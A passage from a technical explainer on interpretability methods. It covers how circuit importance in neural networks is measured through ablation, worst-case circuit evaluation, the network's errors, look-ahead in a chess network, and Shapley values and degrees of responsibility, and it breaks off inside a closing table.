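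The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and the tests correctly showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. This makes the negative result for the Pythia models more convincing. But ACDC had no penalty for overlap, so the study doesn't show that circuits A and B, which Chen and colleagues deliberately made different, also carry out the same computation. Swapping activations between A and B would test this more directly.

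In the same study, switching between whole components and selected connections can change a circuit's percentage more than switching between two circuits. Accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common set, instead of only the selected connections. Ablating whole components therefore tests a much larger part of the network than the listed connections.

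### The Lion King neurons

A group of neurons can also contain several subsets that each change an answer. The interpretability company Goodfire gave an example of intervening on a group in a 2026 essay, *Neural networks are already clean*. As Yavuz describes it, the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The control shows that the group matters more than random neurons do, but it doesn't show whether all 18 are necessary or whether removing other neurons would have the same effect.

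Yavuz studied these questions in three smaller models with different neurons, so the results don't apply directly to Goodfire's group. Each question required two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba and then name Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the end of the prompt with those from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never flipped the answer.

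Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. Replacing 4 of the 12 was enough to flip Qwen3-1.7B's answer to the *Lion King* question, while flipping it took at least 7 in Gemma-3-1B and at least 8 in Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset for each question | Questions with flipping subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
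| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, defined as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the first step's answer. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff after looking at some of the results, so the exact contrast is tentative.

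Separate subsets of neurons can each flip the answer even if the neurons' effects add up perfectly. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.2, any 5 neurons can flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of 5. If the margin is 4.2, it takes 9 neurons, and any two sets of 9 must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, and none is a backup for another. The apparent redundancy comes from counting flips instead of measuring how far the margin falls.

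Yavuz's neurons come fairly close to this additive case. The sum of the single-neuron effects, multiplied by a constant of about 0.8, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. A subset's effect was therefore typically about 20% smaller than the sum of its neurons' effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the study's threshold, but limited numerical precision could have hidden small interactions. The method also selected neurons with strong individual or estimated effects, so it could easily have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

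When Yavuz used activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the original answer, so the flips also don't show that these neurons simply store "Simba".

### Removing redundant parts together

The effects of redundancy on a percentage are easiest to see in toy networks with two parts.

| Arrangement | Both parts intact | Without the first | Without the second | Without both |
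|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: the second adds 7 only if the first is missing | 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Alternatives: either is enough for the full output | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Erasure: the second subtracts 7 if the first is active | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first part supplies the whole output in normal operation, but because it has a backup, its removal fraction is only 30%. The backup's removal fraction is zero. Direct attribution in the normal run correctly gives the first part 100% but does not detect the backup. Removing both parts shows that together they account for the whole output.

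When two parts are alternatives, ablating either one alone gives a removal fraction of zero, which makes it look as if neither matters. A joint ablation again gives 100% for the pair, which corrects that impression but doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them.

Erasure distorts the other measures. The first part writes 10 towards an output of 3, so direct attribution gives it 333%. Its recovered fraction is also 333%, because running the first part alone leaves out the cancellation. Its removal fraction is 100%, which is correct for its net effect, and removing the second part as well doesn't change the result.

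A joint ablation can't distinguish a perfect backup from an alternative that is always active. If the backup added 10 instead of 7, all four measurements would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to compare what the second part does in the normal run with what it does after the first is ablated.

Knowing which parts to remove together is harder. An experimenter can test all 12,090 pairs of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs, but not all of their subsets, which number about 9 × 10^46. A practical approach is to ablate one component, look for later components whose contributions rise, ablate those too, and repeat until nothing else compensates. This can find backups like those in GPT-2 small, but not alternatives whose contributions stay the same. Finding those requires testing combinations, as Yavuz did for 12 neurons.

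Larger joint ablations also cause more general damage, so a complete loss of the behaviour doesn't prove that the parts were substitutes. Removing random groups of the same size and type helps to check this. To measure only a component's direct contribution, an experimenter can instead hold all later components and the normalisation at their original values. In Rushing and Nanda's example, this gives 0.5 instead of 0.2, but it excludes any effect the head normally has through later components.

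## How the measured share depends on the inputs

Removal fractions and recovered fractions are averages over prompts that an experimenter chose, so the same circuit can account for almost none of the output on one set of prompts and all of it on another. Suppose a network has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt. A circuit supplies the entire difference on the one prompt in a thousand that contains a certain word, and contributes nothing on the rest. Ablating the circuit lowers the average logit difference across all prompts from 4 to 3.996, a removal fraction of 0.1%, but the removal fraction is 100% if the experimenter uses only prompts that contain the word.

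An experimenter can get any figure in between by changing how many test prompts contain the word. If half of them do, the circuit's share is 50%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of not containing the word, in which case the measured share is zero.

The measured share also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. When the original prompt contains the word, patching in the circuit's activation from a prompt without the word removes the whole logit difference, but patching in its activation from another prompt with the word changes nothing.

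The 0.1% and the 100% are both correct. The 0.1% is how much the network's average performance depends on the circuit, while the 100% is how much of the output the circuit controls when it acts. The 100% is the relevant figure for someone worried about a search that controls the output only in unusual situations, but measuring it requires knowing which situations to test. A circuit's share holds only for the inputs on which it was measured, just as a heritability estimate in genetics holds only for the population studied.

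### Average and worst case

Published circuits can match a network well on average and still fail badly on particular prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages varied widely from prompt to prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts where three circuits match the network worst: the indirect object circuit, a circuit for the Python documentation task, and one that completes phrases such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

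For each task, they took a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. They replaced the connections outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt and measured the KL divergence between the full network's prediction and the circuit's. They did this once with matched pairs, as in the original data, and once with any corrupted prompt paired with any clean one. In the indirect object task, matched prompts share a place and an object, and only the names differ.

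| Task | Matched pairs, average | Matched pairs, largest | Any pairs, average | Any pairs, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

With matched pairs, the worst case for the indirect object circuit was more than 15 standard deviations above the average. Using unmatched pairs raised that circuit's average divergence almost ninefold and made it look worse than the Python circuit, when it had looked better with matched pairs.

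uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unmatched pairs on the grounds that the published explanation of the indirect object circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. But some of the resulting failures probably come from what the corrupted prompt inserts. In the worst pair, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and in the corrupted prompt Daniel gave a drink after Samuel and Adam went to the garden. The full network answered "Tiffany" and the circuit answered "them", which is a natural way to finish the corrupted prompt.

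The failures with matched pairs are harder to dismiss. In one, Steven and Alicia have fun at the hospital, and then Steven gives a kiss. The network predicted "Alicia", but the circuit strongly favored "Steven". That name doesn't appear in the corrupted prompt, so the circuit had failed at the task itself.

The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, the data contain only eight objects, and four of the ten worst unmatched pairs have a basketball in the clean prompt. A large divergence doesn't always change the top answer. On the later-year task, the circuit gave the same top answer as the network in all ten of the worst unmatched pairs.

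The largest divergence also tends to grow with the number of pairs, so it is a poor basis for comparing studies. Percentiles are more stable. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent pairs are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. This limit does not bound the divergence on the worst 1% of pairs, where the invented circuit above would have all its effect. A limit on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 31,000 pairs. Both limits hold only for prompts drawn the same way, from the same templates and the same eight objects.

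### Prompts the network gets wrong

GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one on 884 (0.9%) of the 100,000 test prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated for the indirect object task. A circuit that always gave the right name the higher probability would therefore match the network on 99.1% of prompts without reproducing any of its errors.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network's behaviour should account for its mistakes, so they measured agreement separately on prompts the network gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A circuit agrees with the network if both output the same name. The table gives the results under mean ablation.

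| Circuit | Network right | Network right, equally close calls | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads found by hand | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

On prompts that the network got wrong, all four circuits agreed with it less often than the 50% expected by chance. There are only two possible names, so a circuit that disagrees with an error gives the right name. The 26 heads were right on about 85% of these prompts. EAP-IG reproduced the most errors, but its circuit contains a fifth of the network's connections.

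Overall agreement depends on the proportion of errors in the test set. For the 26 heads, it is 98.8% when errors occur at their natural rate and 57% when they make up half the prompts.

When the network makes an error, its preference for the wrong answer tends to be weak, so a slight inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse it. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues matched errors with prompts the network answered correctly and with equally strong preference, to within 0.1 logits. They could match 805 of the 884 errors. The third column of the table shows agreement on the matched correct answers. Agreement on the matched errors stayed within a percentage point of the last column. For EAP-IG, matching shrank the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors from 57 to 40 points, so weak preferences explain a good part of the gap. For the 26 heads, the gap shrank only from 84 to 80 points.

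Most of the flips go towards the right name, which suggests that the circuits leave out something that pushes the network towards the wrong one. If the circuits were merely imprecise, they would flip close cases about equally in both directions.

All three automated searches were designed to match the network's full prediction, on errors as well as right answers, so including it would improve the match. But errors were rare and hardly affected the average. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

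### The heads behind the errors

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. They chose 63 additions from 3,574 candidates, each of which restores one attention head at one position in the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points, to 98.9%.

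Simpler changes reproduced a much smaller share of the errors. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41%. Adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, with the constant set so that agreement on right answers fell by about as much.

Many of the 137 newly reproduced errors depend on the object in the sentence. For example, after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the network answers "Courtney". When the researchers replaced what the restored heads read at the object with what they would have read had the object been a snack, the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Much of the object's influence passes through the S-inhibition heads, which normally reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Patching the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit was enough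 to produce the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

This fits the earlier finding that the circuit's failures vary with the object. It also fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that something outside the circuit caused the failures. Neither study establishes which property of the objects matters.

The additions more than triple the number of head positions in the circuit but change its answer on at most about 2.5% of prompts. Like the invented circuit, they account for a negligible share of average performance but determine the outcome in the few cases where they act.

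In other settings the gap between right answers and errors narrows or disappears. On the Python task, where the network is wrong on 35% of prompts, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections agreed with 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. But the gap can also narrow because the circuit does worse on right answers. For the eight heads found by hand on that task, switching from means to resampling cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mostly because agreement on right answers fell from 77% to 47%.

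Results also varied on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the full model's answer on 80.0% of the questions the model got right and 54.9% of those it got wrong. Among right answers chosen by margins as narrow as those of the errors, it matched only 46.7%, so narrow margins account for the whole gap. In Gemma-2 2B, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained on the easier questions after the same adjustment for margin. A gap can also appear when errors are common among the examples used to find a circuit. Errors made up 38% of those examples for Gemma on the harder questions, and a circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of right answers and 54.4% of errors.

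### Whether the same parts recur

Reporting a single percentage for a task also assumes that the network uses roughly the same parts on every prompt. Li and Subramani tested this assumption by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. A prompt's circuit was the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores, and the task's circuit was the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They did this once with heads and MLPs as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons. The results below used EAP-IG as the attribution method.

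| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median proportion of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The same heads and MLPs recur across prompts within a task and across tasks. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur across prompts within the same task. The contrast was similar with relevance patching, a second attribution method.

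Some of the consistency among heads and MLPs is nearly guaranteed by the small number of MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so a prompt's circuit contains about 23 parts, and EAP-IG selected almost entirely MLPs in the Gemma models. Any two sets of 23 MLPs chosen from 26 share at least 20, whatever the prompt or the task.

The computation may vary less than the low figure for neurons suggests. Even in the model with the fewest neurons, the top 10% on each prompt is about 23,000 neurons, and many of those may make little difference. Ablating the few that recurred still caused large losses on most tasks, far larger than ablating random neurons did, though it left accuracy on the indirect object task unchanged. Among circuits of heads and MLPs, addition was an exception, since ablating the parts that belonged only to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other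 tasks.

The attribution method affected the circuits more than the task did. Two circuits found for the same task, one by each method, shared 23% of their combined heads and MLPs, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%.

### Look-ahead in chess puzzles

The measured importance of the look-ahead circuit in Leela Chess Zero depends heavily on the choice of positions. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which the network was likely to look ahead, and they don't claim that it does so everywhere. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply a high probability. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

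They used the weak network again to choose corrupted positions, each differing from the original by a small change, such as an extra pawn. They kept changes that made Leela unlikely to choose the winning move but hardly affected the weak network, so that patching would pick out computations that only Leela performs.

Leela processes the board as a sequence of 64 positions, one per square. If it looks ahead, it might store information about the player's next move at the square where that move would land. Jenner and colleagues intervened on that square and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of that move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves.

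| Intervention | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|
| Patch the next move's landing square at layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Patch whichever unrelated square has the largest effect | 0.55 on average |
| Set to zero one attention weight, which carries information from the next move's landing square to the current move's | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Cut attention to the next move's landing square in heads that follow that piece's movements | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

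A fall of 1.88 in log odds would take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. The single attention weight belongs to head 12 in layer 12, and zeroing it had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A simple probe trained to read the player's next move from the activations was right 92% of the time. These results are good evidence that a future move influences the current one in these puzzles, but the effects are changes in log odds, not fractions of a total.

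The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker when the opponent replied on a different square, and in those puzzles the single attention weight mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

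*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* divided the puzzles further by where each move lands. Head 12 in layer 12 had its largest effect when the opponent captured the moved piece and the player's next move landed elsewhere, and it was especially important if that next move gave checkmate. In two other groups, where the opponent replied on a different square, patching any single head had little effect. An average over all the puzzles therefore depends on how many of each kind pass the filter.

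Requiring Leela to solve every puzzle is like testing a language model's circuit only on prompts the model gets right. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles that Leela fails, in which a winning move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. If look-ahead's share were defined as the proportion of puzzles in which Leela plays the move that look-ahead supports, it would be 100% by construction in the original selection. Across the 23,601 solved and 8,648 failed puzzles, it would be 73%, even on the generous assumption that look-ahead was at work in all of them.

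The failed puzzles also show that a circuit can control an intermediate result without controlling the output. In 61.6% of them, the single attention weight still had a larger effect on the winning move's log odds than the head's other weights combined. Sandmann and colleagues then zeroed that weight in the failed puzzles where patching revealed look-ahead and the winning move still led at the next-to-last layer. The move lost its lead at that layer in 29.9% of these cases, but Leela's final choice was wrong with or without the weight. In 63.4% of failed puzzles, the winning move still led after the last attention step, so the last MLP must have overridden it.

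*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in a newer Leela network. In a position with an immediate checkmate, the network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin, Jin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to defence. One position can't show how often such conflicts occur.

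None of these experiments measures look-ahead's share in ordinary play. Even if look-ahead decided the move in all 22,500 selected puzzles, its share of the original 900,000 could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, depending on how many of the 877,500 discarded puzzles it also decided. If the weak network solves a puzzle, that suggests look-ahead isn't necessary there, but Leela may use it anyway. The puzzle results are even weaker evidence about ordinary positions, which rarely have one clearly winning move.

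To measure the share in ordinary play, an experimenter would have to sample positions from whole games and choose corrupted positions without favouring computations that a weaker network lacks. Jenner and colleagues add that the experimenter would need to better understand how look-ahead combines with Leela's simpler rules, which may support the same move in many positions.

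## Dividing credit among interacting components

When components interact, there is no obvious way to divide the output among them, even with the prompts, behaviour metric and replacement values fixed. Restoring them one at a time gives shares that add up to 100% but depend on the order of restoration. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each component's share over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among people who had earned it together.

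### The Shapley value

When an experimenter restores a component, the resulting change in the behaviour metric is its marginal effect. A component's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all orders. If there are n components, and m(S) is the metric when only those in the set S are intact, then

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ m(S with i) − m(S) ]

where |S| is the number of components in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

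Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four conditions that no other rule meets together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole effect, m(M) − m(∅).
- Symmetry: two components that have the same effect on every set get the same value.
- Null player: a component that never changes the metric gets zero.
- Additivity: if a metric is the sum of two others, each component's value is the sum of its values for those two.

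In the toy network with parts A and B there are only two orders, so the calculation is short.

| Rule | A's effect if restored first | A's effect if restored second | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6A + 4B | 6 | 6 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 if both are on | 0 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 if either is on | 10 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Dividing A's effect by 10 gives its recovered fraction if A is restored first and its removal fraction if A is restored second. The same holds for any circuit if we treat everything outside it as a single part, and the circuit's Shapley value is then the average of the two fractions. In Cheng and colleagues' steering experiment, the circuit had a recovered fraction of 85% and a removal fraction close to 100%, so its Shapley value would be about 92%.

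A and B each get 50% whether the output needs both parts or either one is enough, although removing A destroys the output in the first case and changes nothing in the second. A and B are interchangeable in both cases, so any method that gives interchangeable parts equal shares and makes the shares add up to 100% has to give each 50%. The interaction is +10 when the output needs both parts and −10 when either is enough, so it distinguishes the two cases.

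The average also includes conditions that never occur in normal operation. In the earlier toy network, restoring the backup adds 7 to the output if it is restored first and 0 if it is restored second. Its Shapley value is therefore 3.5, or 35% of the output of 10, even though it adds nothing in a normal run.

### Dividing the rest of the network differently

A component's Shapley value can change when an experimenter divides the rest of the network into different parts, even if the network stays the same. For example, under the rule that either A or B is enough, B might turn out to consist of two attention heads, B1 and B2.

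If each head is enough by itself, the output appears as soon as the experimenter restores any of the three parts. The first part restored gets credit for the whole effect. Each part comes first in a third of the possible orders, so A's value falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

If B works only when both heads are intact, A produces the output unless both heads come before it.

| Order | Part whose restoration produces the output |
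|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | A |
| A, B2, B1 | A |
| B1, A, B2 | A |
| B2, A, B1 | A |
| B1, B2, A | B2 |
| B2, B1, A | B1 |

A gets 2/3 and each head gets 1/6. Dividing B more finely changes A's share more. If B consists of n parts that are each enough on their own, A gets 1/(n + 1), and if B needs all n parts, A gets n/(n + 1). With 99 parts, A gets 1% in the first case and 99% in the second. A's removal fraction stays at 0% and its recovered fraction at 100% however B is divided, because both measures treat everything outside A as one block.

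Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, see an advantage in being able to group several parts into one and recalculate. However, the group's value need not equal the sum of its members' values. In the examples above, B gets 1/2 when treated as one part, but its two heads get a total of 2/3 or 1/3 when treated separately.

When components interact, as they do in an attention head, a component's Shapley value can depend on how the others are grouped. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a head's importance among its queries, keys and values, each of which can carry information from either the clean or the corrupted prompt. If a head helps only when all three carry clean information, each gets 1/3 of the credit. But queries and keys affect the head's output only through the attention pattern they produce together, so an experimenter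 could reasonably treat the pattern as one part, and the values would then get 1/2.

### Estimating the values by sampling

Exact Shapley values require a measurement for every subset of components, and the number of subsets doubles with each added component. Researchers therefore sample random orders for adding the components and average each component's marginal effect across them. The estimate is unbiased, but each order takes about one measurement per component.

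*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses Shapley values to divide credit for the accuracy of Inception-v3, an image classifier, among its 17,216 filters. Each filter responds to one pattern across an image. Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by replacing its output with its average over a set of images.

The calculation removed filters from the full network in a random order, and two shortcuts made it feasible. The first counted the effects of all remaining filters as zero once accuracy fell below a threshold. The second stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval showed clearly whether it belonged in the top 100. Each shortcut cut the computation by nearly a factor of ten. The size of the first reduction suggests that accuracy usually collapsed after about a tenth of the filters were removed. If so, nearly all the credit comes from combinations in which most of the network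 is intact.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
| 30 with the highest values | No better than guessing |
| 20 at random | Unchanged |

When filters were ranked by integrated gradients, it took about twice as many removals to do similar damage. The Shapley ranking is good at finding filters that the network can't lose, but this doesn't mean those 30 filters have nearly all the credit. If a network needed every one of 100 filters, each would have a value of 1%, and removing any 30 would destroy the output even though their values add up to only 30%.

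Values can also be negative. In a smaller network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a demographically balanced test set. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

### Fitting a line to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, score components by how well the scores predict new ablations. For each input, they

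1. ablate a random subset of the components, usually a few percent of them,
2. record the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one,
3. repeat this tens of thousands of times with different subsets, and
4. fit a linear model, in which the predicted margin is a constant plus the sum of the weights of the intact components.

A component's weight is its estimated contribution. Shah and colleagues then ablate new random subsets and compare the measured margins with the predictions.

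| Model | Components | Share ablated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, on short stories | 64,512 rows of weights | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, on yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten rows | 2.5% | 0.66 |

For ResNet-50, adding up the effects of ablating filters one at a time gave predictions that had a correlation of only 0.34 with the effects of ablating them jointly. Weights fitted to joint ablations predict these effects better and are also useful for editing a network. Ablating eight of ResNet-50's filters, chosen by their weights, lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and preserved its overall accuracy.

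But a high correlation doesn't show that components contribute independently. Suppose the output is 10 when parts A and B are both on and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. Coding on as 1 and off as 0, the best linear model is −2.5 + 5A + 5B, which predicts −2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5 when the real outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.82, close to the figure for GPT-2, even though the whole output comes from an interaction. If either part alone is enough to produce 10, the weights are still 5 and 5, and only the constant changes, to +2.5.

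The weights also depend on which subsets the experimenter samples. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes a version of the regression that gives the exact Shapley values by counting very small and very large subsets most heavily. Shah and colleagues instead sample networks that are mostly intact. Their weights describe moderate damage, and predictions get worse as the amount of damage moves away from the amount used for fitting. In a classifier of small images, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when they ablated 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for fitting.

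Regression weights don't have to add up to the whole output, and they too depend on how the experimenter divides the network. When every combination is equally common, A's weight is 1/2 of the output in the network where either A or B is enough. If B is divided into two heads and every combination is still equally common, A's weight becomes 1/4 if each head is enough on its own, and 3/4 if B needs both.

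### Applications to language models

Dixit and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Experts are alternative MLPs, and each layer has eight of them and uses two for each token. Sampling 1,000 orderings of the experts took almost nine days on one processor. The researchers then used the values from arithmetic tasks to choose which experts to remove, and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the full model solved about 65% of the time. Removing the 40 experts with the highest values reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the 70 with the lowest values reduced it by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-value expert.

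A group of experts can be indispensable even if each one has a low value. If each of 100 experts could do a task alone, each would have a value of 1%, but removing all 100 would still stop the network from doing the task. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of overlap can't be detected from individual values.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) reports how each head's effect varies with which other heads are ablated, rather than averaging over orders to get one number per head. The team used mean ablation to test all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which gave each head's effect in all 512 combinations of the other nine. S-inhibition head 8.6 raised the logit difference by about 0.3 in its least favourable combination and 1.8 in its most favourable one. Head 10.0, a name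 mover, lowered the difference by 0.24 when the other nine heads were ablated, but raised it by 0.78 in its best combination.

The results for pairs of heads fit what researchers already knew about the circuit. The clearest overlap was between duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5, which both signal, in different ways, that a name has occurred twice. The strongest cooperation was between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, which pass its signal on.

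Scoring each pair of components isn't always enough to capture how they interact. Suppose an output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on. Knowing two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output without the third, so the effect belongs to all three together. Aghilar and colleagues prove that some standard scores for pairs are zero in this case, while others divide the three-way effect among the pairs as if the pairs had produced it.

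Interactions matter in larger models too. *ProxySPEX* (2025) zeroed random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured accuracy on multiple-choice history questions, and used the results to choose which heads to keep. Fitting the results with a model that included interactions led to better choices than fitting a linear one, at every number of heads tested. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in deeper layers, so a linear score is probably least reliable there.

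Some newer methods assume that such interactions are limited. *MinShap* (2026) assumes that if restoring a circuit has no effect in a partly intact network, restoring it will also have no effect when more of the network is intact. The paper acknowledges that redundancy, nonlinear interactions and compensation after an ablation can violate this assumption. Even the toy network that needs both parts violates it, since restoring A has no effect until B is on.

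### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that makes no attempt to divide a total. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a candidate wins an election. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

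Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. One voter's choice would matter only if five others had voted the other way, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. The eleven degrees add up to 11/6, or 183%. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1 and the degrees add up to 6, or 600%. If the votes against the winner are held fixed, each supporter's Shapley value is 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the second.

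This measure distinguishes the two toy networks, which have the same Shapley values. A's degree is 1 when both parts are needed for the output, and 1/2 when either is enough. The measure also applies to Yavuz's *Lion King* experiment, where flipping Qwen3-1.7B's answer required changing at least 4 of 12 neurons. If only those 12 can change, each neuron in a smallest set that flips the answer has a degree of 1/4, because the answer depends on that neuron once the other three have changed.

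For a continuous output such as a logit difference, an experimenter must choose a threshold, and that choice can completely change the result. Under the rule 6A + 4B, the normal output is 10.

| Outcome to explain | A's degree | B's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Output above 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output above 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output above 8 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the network differently can also change A's degree, but less consistently than it changes Shapley values. If B consists of two heads and either is enough on its own, treating them as separate components lowers A's degree from 1/2 to 1/3. If B needs both heads, A's degree stays at 1/2, because disabling one head already makes the output depend on A.

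In that last network, B1 and B2 also have degrees of 1/2. This seems wrong, because A belongs to both of the smallest sets that stop the output when disabled, {A, B1} and {A, B2}, while each head belongs to only one. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises this objection with an example of the same form. The Shapley values, 2/3 for A and 1/6 for each head, reflect the difference.

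Degrees of responsibility can depend on what a causal model includes as well as on how it divides things. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's would have. If the model records only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's degree is 0, since his rock never reached the bottle. Suzy's is 1, provided the analysis may keep Billy's rock from hitting even when Suzy doesn't throw. Experimenters do something similar when they freeze later components to stop a backup from responding. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that no single choice of variables is right, and sees it as an advantage that the definition focuses disagreements on which model best describes the events.

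A Shapley value based only on final outputs gives Suzy and Billy 50% each, because those outputs are the same for a perfect backup as for an alternative that is always active.

### Which question each measure answers

The measures disagree even in a two-part network because they describe different experiments, or different averages over experiments.

| Measure | Practical question | A, if both parts are needed | A, if either is enough |
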